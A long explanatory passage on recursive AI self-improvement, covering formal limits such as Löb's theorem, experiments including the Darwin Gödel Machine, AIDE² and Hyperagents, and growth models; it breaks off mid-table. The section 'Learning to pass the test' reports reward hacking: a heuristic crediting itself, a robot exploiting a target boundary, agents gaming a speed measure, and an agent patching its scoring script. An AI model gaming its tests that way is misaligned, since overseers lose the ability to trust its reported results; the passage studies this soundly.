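The simplest way round Löb's theorem is to give each parent stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₇ can trust a successor using T₆, but that successor can prove less about its own successors, even if it is more intelligent than its parent. After seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

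Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory, although a finite supply of rewrites might be enough for a finite goal. If each generation gains 10%, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations, so an agent could start with T₄₉. But somebody would have to choose the number in advance, and every rewrite approved this way, however minor, would use up a level.

An agent can also trust its successor too much. Fallenstein and Soares describe the procrastination paradox, in which an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later. Either way, the button will get pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that relies on ordinary set theory can't prove that its successor's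 reasoning is sound, so it avoids the paradox by pressing the button now.

Fallenstein found a less restrictive arrangement, an infinite sequence of true theories in which each can trust the next, but only on claims that some condition holds at every time t, where a computer can check the condition for any particular t. One such condition is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", if the environment is computable. Each agent moves up the sequence instead of down, so it never runs out of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to comparisons of total future reward, provided that the rewards are computable and later ones count for progressively less.

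*Vingean Reflection*, a discussion of open problems, describes two later constructions that avoid both Löb's obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Neither settles the problem, partly because it is still unclear how an agent could naturally come to trust its own reasoning.

Another approach is to replace certainty with probability. An agent that is 99% confident in its successor's conclusions doesn't have to prove that they are all true. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility and use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all situations in advance.

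Avoiding Löb's theorem doesn't make an agent's trust sensible. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probability-based system was subject to almost the same form of the procrastination paradox as proof-based systems.

### Who needs certainty?

AI laboratories train a new model, test it and keep the old one in case something goes wrong. They don't require a proof that everything the new model concludes will be true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent any of this. The theorem also doesn't prevent a parent from checking a particular proof its successor has produced, or from proving that the successor is as reliable as the parent. For example, an engineer who replaces a proof checker with a faster one can prove that the new checker accepts only proofs the old one would have accepted. This doesn't show that the old checker was reliable, but it does show that the replacement adds no new risk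 of accepting a bad proof.

The researchers who studied the obstacle didn't expect practical AI to work entirely by proof. MIRI describes proof-based agents as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about successors, not as a forecast. A MIRI researcher, commenting on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains that the AI systems in question need not resemble theorem-provers any more than people do.

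A better reason to want near-certainty is that risk accumulates over a long chain of self-modifications. If each accepted change has a 1% chance of doing serious harm, the chance of at least one harmful change is 39% over 49 generations and almost 100% over 4,608. To keep the total risk over 4,608 generations to 1%, the risk from each change would have to be about two in a million. Few tests of a general-purpose system could establish a risk that low. A laboratory can undo a harmful change it notices, but it might miss one that damaged the AI's ability to detect its own mistakes.

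Tests may also become less reliable as the gaps between generations grow, because the people or systems designing the tests are less able to anticipate what the successor can do. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, because it follows the same simple rules however intelligent the proof's author is.

Finding proofs is also much easier than when Schmidhuber had to answer the objection that AI systems couldn't prove non-trivial theorems without human help. AI systems now write very long proofs that a computer can check step by step. But someone still has to state what a system should prove. "This circuit multiplies any two 32-bit numbers correctly" is already a precise claim, but "AI_2 will be a better researcher than AI_1" needs a formal definition of good research and a formal description of the world in which AI_2 will do it.

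Schmidhuber replies that researchers can formalise any assumptions they make about an uncertain environment. As an illustration, he gives a theorem that, under certain conditions, a certain input will arrive within 15,597 steps with a probability above 99.8%. A machine could derive such a figure only from axioms about its environment, and nobody knows the right axioms for future discoveries. If the axioms allow for every computable environment, calculating the expected reward is intractable. Narrower axioms make proofs easier to find but are more likely to be false.

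Asking for proofs about the program itself is more realistic. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin proposes that every self-modification should come with a proof, so that people can establish properties of the system even as it changes. For example, a proof might show that the system never writes to certain files. That would make self-modification safer, but it wouldn't show that the new version was more intelligent.

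Löb's theorem therefore limits what a system can prove about its successor in advance, not how much better the successor can be. A laboratory that insisted on proof would mostly be limited to improvements it could state exactly, such as faster kernels, which mainly make the successor cheaper. Larger intelligence gaps are more likely to come from changes to architecture, data or training, whose effects a laboratory discovers by trying them.

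### Does a system have to understand itself to keep improving?

Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition for sustained self-improvement. They start from von Neumann's threshold of complexity for machines that build machines, and suggest that the threshold for AI is introspection, which they define as a system's ability to simulate its own operation. Below this threshold, they expect errors to accumulate and progress to stall.

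Zhang and colleagues' model is a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and modifies the code accordingly. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a 1938 result in computability theory, guarantees that such a program exists if the evaluation and modification procedures always finish. Zhang and colleagues prove that a program of this kind can reach any other program through a finite series of modifications. Conversely, any finite, self-contained program that can deliberately modify every part of itself must contain a complete description of itself and a way to execute it.

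These results show what a program can change but don't show that the changes are improvements. The programs it can reach include all the bad ones, and Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can determine whether a modification is an improvement. They acknowledge that introspection doesn't guarantee steadily better performance. Even a one-line program that prints its own code contains a self-description, and it can't improve anything.

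The word "self-contained" excludes most of what happens in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues point out that current language models have not been shown to be able to read and alter their own weights, which are far too large to fit in a model's input. But an agent can edit the training code and start a new run without reading any weights, much as a breeder can improve a crop without sequencing its genes. Evolution also improved living things without simulating anything in advance, even though they carry a description of themselves in their DNA.

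Exact self-simulation also generally saves no computation, because a program must do at least a million steps of work to simulate a million of its own steps. To find out this way whether a new training method produces a better model, a system would have to carry out the training, which amounts to an ordinary experiment. An approximate self-model would need less computation, but its predictions would have to be tested.

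Zhang and colleagues cite mixed evidence on how well current models know themselves. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict the first. Another study, of 21 models, found no such advantage. They also cite findings that models' attempts to refine their own answers soon stop helping. A lack of introspection could explain this, but so could a lack of reliable feedback, which would hold back even a system that understood itself perfectly.

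Self-knowledge could still affect the size of the gaps. An agent that knew why it failed at certain research tasks might find an improvement in 20 experiments where another needed 200. If its successor inherited that knowledge, the reduction could be a recursive gain. Researchers could test this by giving some copies of an agent accurate records of its past failures and other copies the records of a different agent, then comparing how many experiments each needs to make the same improvement.

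## Do programs that improve themselves by trial get better at improving?

A program can test a change to its own code even if it can't prove the change is an improvement. It runs the new version on some test tasks and keeps the change if the score goes up. Programs have worked this way for more than forty years, and many have raised their scores a great deal. Few experiments have checked whether they also got better at finding the next improvement, which is much harder to tell.

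An early example is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in 1981. *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (Zhao Zhimin, 2026), a survey on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes how it worked. EURISKO solved problems with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and it could also write, edit and rate heuristics. It applied this process to itself as well. It competed in a national tournament for Traveller TCS, a game of space battles, and designed its fleet by simulating battles and adjusting after defeats. It won in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. But one heuristic's rating climbed almost to the maximum without any important discovery, because that heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic discovered something.

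The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), from 2023, begins with a short program, the improver, which asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the best one. The improver then does the same with its own code. The rewritten improver helped when the model was GPT-4, but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, according to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), an audit of 114 studies of self-improving systems.

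### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The first agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The agent could change anything in its own Python code, including its tools, its prompts and the way it organised its work. It could not change the model's weights or the program that ran the experiment. That program repeated the same steps for 80 rounds:

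1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has four offspring is about as likely to become a parent as one that scores 25% and has two. Every agent in the archive has some chance, so the search can return to an agent that looked unpromising at first.

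Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where an agent has to resolve reported problems in real Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the 50 tasks was probably larger because the search selects whichever version happens to do best on them.

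The agents gave themselves editing tools that could show selected lines and replace selected text instead of whole files. They also began to make several attempts at each task and have a language model choose the best. The changes also helped when the agents ran on other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the first agent's score.

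Two control runs tested whether the design mattered. In one, the first agent did all the rewriting, even as the agents in the archive improved. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the experimenters removed the archive, so every round started from the newest version that could still edit code. One bad change then made later improvements harder. The full system beat both controls on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the new versions in rounds 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents, but the archive kept them, so later rounds could build on them and produce agents that beat all their predecessors.

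The run with a fixed rewriter suggests that better agents also made better rewriters. Zhang, Hu and colleagues expected this because rewriting an agent's code is itself a coding task. They acknowledge that they are assuming coding benchmarks reflect the ability to self-improve.

That assumption fails outside coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the Darwin Gödel Machine to predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and to designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The median score on each task was zero. The system uses a fixed, hand-written step, designed for coding, to turn test results into instructions for the next change. When people rewrote this step for the new tasks, the scores rose to 0.590 and 0.348. The researchers then asked agents from these customised runs to improve a program that grades solutions to mathematics problems. After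 50 attempts, the median gain was zero, so the agents had not learned a general skill at improving programs.

### High scores and good descendants

A version's own score can also mislead within coding. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark performance and their potential for further self-improvement. They estimate an agent's potential by combining the benchmark scores of its descendants.

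Suppose agent A scores 45% and its descendants score around 40%, while agent B scores 38% and its descendants reach 55%. A search that favours high scorers would develop A more than B, even though B produces better descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides which agents to develop further by estimating how well their descendants will perform.

This weakens the inference from a better coder to a better self-improver, but the new measure also has limits. *What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that the estimates depend on the search that produced the descendants. An agent might also have good descendants because its code is tidy and easy to extend, rather than because it is good at rewriting code. When every agent rewrites itself, it is hard to separate its skill at rewriting from the quality of the code it starts with.

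Descendants that do well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment from the paper on a rival system, the Mendel Gödel Machine. In that experiment, a scaffold that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had evolved lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, which had played no part in its evolution, while the Mendel Gödel Machine gained 10.0 points. The Mendel Gödel Machine improved much more on the 60 tasks that guided its evolution, from 50.8% to 93.2% accuracy.

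### Eight days without supervision

The Darwin Gödel Machine practised programming, which was meant to make it better at self-improvement. A more direct approach is to select agents for their skill at AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that does this.

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent writes and tests code to raise the score on a given task. The tasks include training models, finding heuristics for hard combinatorial problems and improving the scaffolds of other agents. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and checks whether its results improve. Weco used its own production agent, the result of two years of human work, for the outer loop, and a stripped-down relative of that agent as the first research agent. Every version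 had the same dollar budget for each task, so none could do better just by spending more.

AIDE² ran on its own for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites. It accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence than it seems. Every grade includes some luck, so a new version can beat the record without being any better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if 99 proposals were exactly as good as the original and their errors were independent, the system would still accept 4.2 of them on average. The three AIDE² runs averaged 4.3. Real rewrites often make an agent worse, so luck alone would probably produce fewer than 4.2. The timing is more encouraging. Lucky records become rarer over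 a run because each must beat the last, and under the same assumptions only about 1.6 would come at step 20 or later. The eight-day run accepted five after that point.

Tasks that had no influence on the selection are a better test. Srikanth and colleagues used four outside benchmarks, covering programming contests, machine learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four. Weather forecasting was unlike anything in the selection tasks. The evolved agents found the same family of improvements to a forecasting model on every attempt, while the original and production agents each found a comparable solution on at most one attempt in three. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final one on the machine learning competitions and weather forecasting.

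Many of the accepted changes concerned how to do research. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried could descend from a single draft. The final agent maintains five strategies and divides its attempts between promising and neglected ones. Every five steps, it also develops its best solution with a different strategy. It reads a short summary of past attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks.

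These are plausible ways to become a better improver, but the main run couldn't show that they had this effect, because the production agent did all the rewriting and the research agents it improved never took over.

### Learning to pass the test

EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic is an early case of what researchers now call reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Self-improvement by trial is especially vulnerable to this because, if a version scores higher by exploiting a flaw in the test, the loop keeps that version and builds on it.

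Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics system that accepted a new skill only after testing it with replays, trials in new scenes and a separate task. It ran for 123 rounds and never completed the task it was meant to learn. The test for whether the robot had reached its target used a spherical boundary, and the system learned to stop on the boundary's surface. In another study, a language model learned from its own judgement of its answers. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Judges based on other companies' models accepted many of the same errors, so having another AI check the answers would not have solved the problem.

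The most common defence is to hide part of the test. AIDE² does this at several levels. While a research agent works on a task, it sees only a public score. The outer loop selects agents by a private score on data they never see, so exploiting the public data does not help an agent get selected. The four outside benchmarks then check whether the selected agents have become too specialised in the private tests.

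Later versions engaged in less reward hacking, which is encouraging. Srikanth and colleagues asked successive versions to speed up kernels, a kind of task absent from the selection tests. Each agent could see how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The experimenters then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the speed-up remained. The original agent gamed the visible measure in 55% of cases, the version from step 47 in 39%, and the final version still did so in 32%. The production agent's rate was 39%. Nobody had selected the agents for honesty on kernels, but the experiment doesn't show which changes were responsible for the decline.

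A hidden test loses some of its value each time someone uses it to choose between versions. If the loop picks the best of 100 versions by their hidden scores, the winner probably owes part of its score to luck, even though no version saw the questions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if all versions were equally good and the errors were normally distributed, the winner's score would exceed its true level by about 2.5 times the typical error in a single score. Developers can reduce the problem by requiring stronger evidence before they accept a change. In one set of experiments, a method called REUSE cut the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero.

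Hidden questions also help little if the test's grader shares the weaknesses of the system's own grader. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that evolves its own graders, produced a mathematical prover that appeared to beat a human-designed one. When the experimenters removed the system's own grader from the panel of graders, the prover scored 4.03 and the human design scored 4.08.

Many studies don't take even the basic precaution of evaluating the result on tasks that played no part in selection. Of the 90 studies in the audit that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 60% did. In a random sample that people checked closely, the figure was 45%. Only 22% of the 90 repeated the full loop and independently tested the results of at least two runs.

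In the AIDE² run, the scoring script for one task crashed whenever a single test case failed. The final agent's code includes a patch that prevents the crash. The patch was helpful, but an agent that can repair its scoring script could presumably also weaken it.

### Same start, same budget

Even a perfectly reliable test of each new version wouldn't settle whether the system has become a better improver. Suppose version 10 of a program adds two points to its own score and version 20 adds six. Version 20 may be better at improving programs, or its code may have more easy improvements left. A better improver may also make smaller gains because it starts from a program that already scores near the maximum. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if each state of the program always comes with the same improver, no number of ordinary runs can distinguish between these explanations.

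To compare the original improver with its improved version, the experimenter gives each a copy of the same third system to work on and an equal budget. Independent tests then show which copy gained more. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test.

In the audit, 26 studies claimed to have produced a better improver, and 23 of them reported a relevant comparison. The new process did better in 22 of those. But only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets. Another seven resembled the Darwin Gödel Machine's control run, which keeps the improver fixed. Comparing against such a run tests whether letting the improver change helps, but the two runs soon diverge, so the improvers are no longer working on the same programs.

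The four studies are STOP, MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS. AIDE² and Hyperagents ran similar tests.

| System | What the experimenters compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | Original and rewritten improver on the same tasks and starting solutions | Rewritten improver helped with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| MetaRSI | Original and updated improver on copies of one system | Gains of 4.9 and 7.2 points |
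| Sivia | Original and learned method for updating the same skill | Learned method better |
| MASS | First model and its successor as optimizers on the same tasks | Successor better |
| AIDE² | Production agent and evolved agent, each rewriting the same research agent | Final grades of 0.782 and 0.780, inconclusive |
| Hyperagents | Original and evolved improver on the same starting program | Median gains of 0.0 and 0.620 |

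The MASS result is doubtful because AI judges graded the improvement, and one of the judges had also generated the practice tasks. On two benchmarks with executable tests, scores stayed flat.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result of the four. Its system, MetaRSI, can change its training data, scaffold and weights. A higher level decides the order of these changes and rewrites the rules for proposing them. The same model plays every role, so the gains can't come from a stronger teacher. With the same starting system and budget, the updated improver added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original.

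*What Improves, Who Drives It* reports a total gain after five periods of improvement of 26.2 points with updates to the improver and 20.7 without. Of that 5.5-point difference, 2.3 points came from the single period in the swap test. The gains shrank from one period to the next on both paths. The budgets exclude the resources used to update the improver, which Tan and colleagues counted separately, but anyone deciding whether the update was worthwhile would have to include them.

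MetaRSI thus appears to have become a better improver while its steps shrank. Meeting Sunehag's definition of a recursive gain is harder than passing a swap test, because AI_2 must improve on its own level, where the easy improvements may be gone. A swap test starts both improvers from the same place, so it can show that the designer has got better, but not that it has done so quickly enough to keep the gaps from shrinking.

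Srikanth and colleagues call their version the "ignition test". In one arm, the production agent rewrote the research agent accepted at step 47, and in the other, this evolved agent rewrote itself. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps. The production agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.782 and the evolved agent's at 0.780. The evolved agent approached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent, but three runs are too few to show that it was faster, and more would have been too expensive. The production agent was also a strong baseline, since it had discovered the step-47 version. The test therefore leaves open whether the evolved agent had become a better improver than its stripped-down ancestor.

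In late September 2026, Zhao judged that there was not yet enough public evidence of recursive gain, which he also calls ignition. He made the same point about OpenAI's index of self-improvement ability, which measures skill at research tasks.

A version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 reports the most striking result since then. A hyperagent combines two programs, one that does the task and one that rewrites both. It can therefore change the rewriting process, including the step that the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed. The experimenters let hyperagents evolve on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then gave them the unfamiliar task of improving a program that grades mathematics solutions. During this test, the rewriting program could no longer change itself.

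Chen, Zhu and Zheng, whose audit stopped in mid-October, excluded the transfer experiment in *Hyperagents* from their strict category because the evolved task program moved to the new job along with the evolved improver. The November version of *Hyperagents* tests the two separately, and nearly all the benefit came from the evolved improver. When both improvers started from the original task program and had 50 attempts, the evolved improver raised the median score by 0.620 and the original by 0.0. Transferring the evolved task program without its improver gave a median gain of 0.100.

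The size of the difference depends partly on the starting point. The original program scored zero because it didn't put its answers in the required format, not because the language model couldn't grade mathematics, so some of the gain must have come from fixing the format. The budgets allowed the same number of attempts, but the attempts may not have cost the same. In a longer experiment, hyperagents could keep changing their improvers for 200 rounds. Those that started from the evolved version reached a median of 0.640, and those that started from the original reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. The evolved improver gave its successors a head start, but there is little evidence that it raised their final scores.

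The changes the hyperagents made to themselves help explain this. They added a record of each version's performance and a memory of what earlier versions had tried and why it had failed. A program without a memory gains a lot by adding one, but it can do this only once, and later improvements to the memory will probably help less. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. To show that, an experimenter would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that the improver's advantage kept growing.

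### Changing how models learn

Most of these systems rewrite scaffolds without changing the language model. If Ord is right that an agent with fixed weights will eventually run out of useful changes to its scaffold, this limits how much they can improve. A more ambitious approach would be to have an agent try to improve the algorithm models use to learn.

*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can do this. It consists of ten research projects, each with working code for training a model. An agent has four hours to improve the training algorithm, and its code then has twelve hours to run. The agent never sees the final evaluation. A score of 0.1 matches the project's existing algorithm, and 1.0 is the best possible. Across 29 configurations of six AI systems, the mean score was 0.166. The best system reached 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the existing algorithm to the optimum.

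Of the 263 submissions in which agents changed anything, 141 did not change how the model learns. These averaged 0.126, while the 122 that did averaged 0.226. The gap may be partly because stronger agents are more willing to attempt the harder change, so forcing a weak agent to rewrite the learning algorithm might not help.

Agents changed the learning process more often when they spent more effort on reasoning. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed it rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. At the lowest setting, the agents scored slightly worse on average than if they had left the code unchanged. At the highest, they closed about a tenth of the gap between the existing algorithm and the optimum.

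## Do better designers outpace the growing difficulty of improvement?

A better designer can make smaller improvements than its predecessor if the remaining ones are harder to find. MetaRSI, for example, became a better improver while its gains shrank from one period to the next. If Chalmers's proportionality thesis is right, each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in what a system can design, and cases like MetaRSI are exceptions. The evidence on both sides comes from human inventors, evolution and industrial research, and was collected for other purposes.

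### Turing and the average person

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability is relatively small, but that it led to the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance". He therefore expects a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to produce breakthroughs and to make the next generation improve by well over 10%.

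The example has several weaknesses. Whether Turing was slightly or vastly better than average depends on the scale used. The thesis also concerns the intelligence of the systems people design, and the computers of Turing's day were far less intelligent than the average person. And Turing's field was ready for the idea. The logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at an equivalent definition of computation in 1936, the year Turing published his. Still, people with very similar brains differ enormously in what they can invent, so there is no sign that design ability levels off within the human range.

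Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. They could arise, for example, if a designer who makes only small changes gets stuck, like a walker who always heads uphill and ends up on a minor peak. He replies that a mind can vary in so many ways that some path upwards will probably remain. A designer can also notice a promising kind of system that is very different from the current one and build it directly, which he calls "hill-leaping". More intelligent designers are presumably better at this. Current AI agents are not very good at it. In AI4AI-Bench, more than half of their modified submissions left the learning process unchanged.

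He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought us close to the highest possible intelligence. That is a good reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but it doesn't show how much work each further step would take.

### Reinvesting intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks whether a system that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent gains enough to keep improving. He illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Such a reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

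Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, meaning that each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, and its output doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same return per round can therefore produce very different speeds, depending on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky uses the reactor because it helps to start with a simple process, and he doesn't claim that AI resembles uranium.

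He then describes three positions on the returns to intelligence. One, the "fizzle", holds that k is below 1 because most computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance. Suppose that w units of work bring a gain of ln w, which the system reinvests. With 1,000 units, the gain is 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the gain only to 6.915.

In the "combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. The world economy is full of intelligent agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, without collapsing or exploding. On this view, which Yudkowsky roughly attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, replacing some of those agents with AI would gradually raise the growth rate.

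The case for an "explosion", with k well above 1, begins with human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection therefore kept producing large gains without exponentially more time, even though it doesn't become more intelligent as it goes. A designer that did become more intelligent should do better still. Yudkowsky admits this version is "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection and engineering also search in different ways, so a step that was easy for one may be hard for the other. The argument also relies on a single lineage, which we study because it produced us.

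His other argument is stronger. Advances in agriculture, science and computers helped people make further advances, but human brains stayed essentially the same throughout. People could not use what they gained to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms. An AI could use its gains to make the equivalent of all three improvements to itself, so its growth could be much faster than the human economy's.

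This also helps explain why the parody about a "teaching explosion" doesn't refute the thesis. Chalmers suspects that the limits of the human brain would bring diminishing returns, and he doubts that any simple extension of ordinary teacher training would produce the first superteacher. However good the teachers become, their pupils have the same kind of brain, whereas an AI designer can change the learner itself as well as its training. The parody applies much better to an agent that rewrites only its scaffold, because it improves the instructions for a fixed model.

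### When good ideas get harder to find

An AI that can change its own brain may still run out of easy changes. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish live near the surface and bite readily, while the last are deep and wary. He cites figures from several industries:

- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it produced less than one.
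- From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.
- From 1971 to 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. The industry kept to Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, only by greatly increasing the money and labour it spent.

The semiconductor figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Thorstad sees no reason to expect AI research to be an exception to the pattern. He puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion, because it would require extraordinary growth for a long time.

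*Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, notes that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes substantial when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. Gains in the researchers' ability compound as well. Suppose each of 49 generations makes the next step 5% harder and is 10% more productive than the one before. By the end, a step takes 11 times as much work, but the researchers are 107 times as productive, so the step takes a tenth as long as the first. If each step instead becomes 15% harder, the last one takes almost nine times as long as the first. Besides his evidence that ideas get harder to find, Thorstad therefore needs evidence that the difficulty grows faster than the researchers' ability.

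His semiconductor example weakens his argument on this point. From 1971 to 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. The industry therefore got about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort. If chips had done the research, and twice the capacity had meant twice the labour, the workforce would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work.

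In AI, a better product can also be a better or cheaper researcher. Better drugs and better wheat don't do research, so those industries had to pay for every extra scientist. Thorstad's figures come from industries whose products don't do research. They are good evidence that research gets harder, but we can't infer much from them about what happens when the products can do research too.

Past growth does not guarantee future growth, though. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad points out that the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Ord notes that the economist Michael Kremer found the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. A feedback loop can evidently run for a very long time and then stop within a few decades.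 Semiconductor research may be another example, since many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and most of the others think it already has.

### Effort divided by resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the dispute as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

The rate of improvement can be modelled as optimisation power (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). If AI supplies the effort, optimisation power grows as the system improves. Chalmers and Yudkowsky emphasise that growth, while Thorstad emphasises the growth of recalcitrance.

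The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* finds mixed evidence on recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements. In many industries, costs fall steadily as cumulative production rises, which might suggest that improvement gets easier. But Nagy and colleagues (2013) showed that, in a variety of industries with exponentially falling costs, production doubles in less time than costs take to halve, so each halving takes more than one doubling of production. Progress elsewhere in the economy also reduces costs, which makes an industry's own efforts look more effective than they are. However, these curves mostly reflect what firms learn by making things, rather than by doing research.

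Bostrom's ratio helps sort the arguments, but it doesn't specify how quickly effort or resistance changes. Economists have borrowed an equation from the theory of economic growth to describe those rates.

### Jones's equation

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of how researchers produce new technology. Ord gives its central equation as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology. For AI, it is the efficiency of the software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of computing power can supply.
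- **dA/dt** is how fast A is rising.
- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. It has nothing to do with the δ in Chalmers's argument, which is a minimum gap.
- **λ** (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate or obstruct one another's work. It is at most 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their total output by only 52%, since 2^0.6 is 1.52.
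- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth that a fixed team can achieve by 1.41, since 2^0.5 is 1.41.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

This is Bostrom's ratio with a definite formula for each part. If the number of researchers, L, is constant, A's percentage growth rate falls as A rises. To keep that rate steady, a society needs ever more researchers. This fits the twentieth century, when the number of researchers rose exponentially but the rate of economic growth stayed roughly constant.

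Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

L = C × A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). As A increases, the growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Progress therefore accelerates when the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1.

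The same ratio gives the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of research effort can pay for. To keep growth steady, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of L supports λ/β doublings of A. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, and Burtsev uses it for something else again.)

The table compares two cases in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes six months.

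| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns ratio, r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
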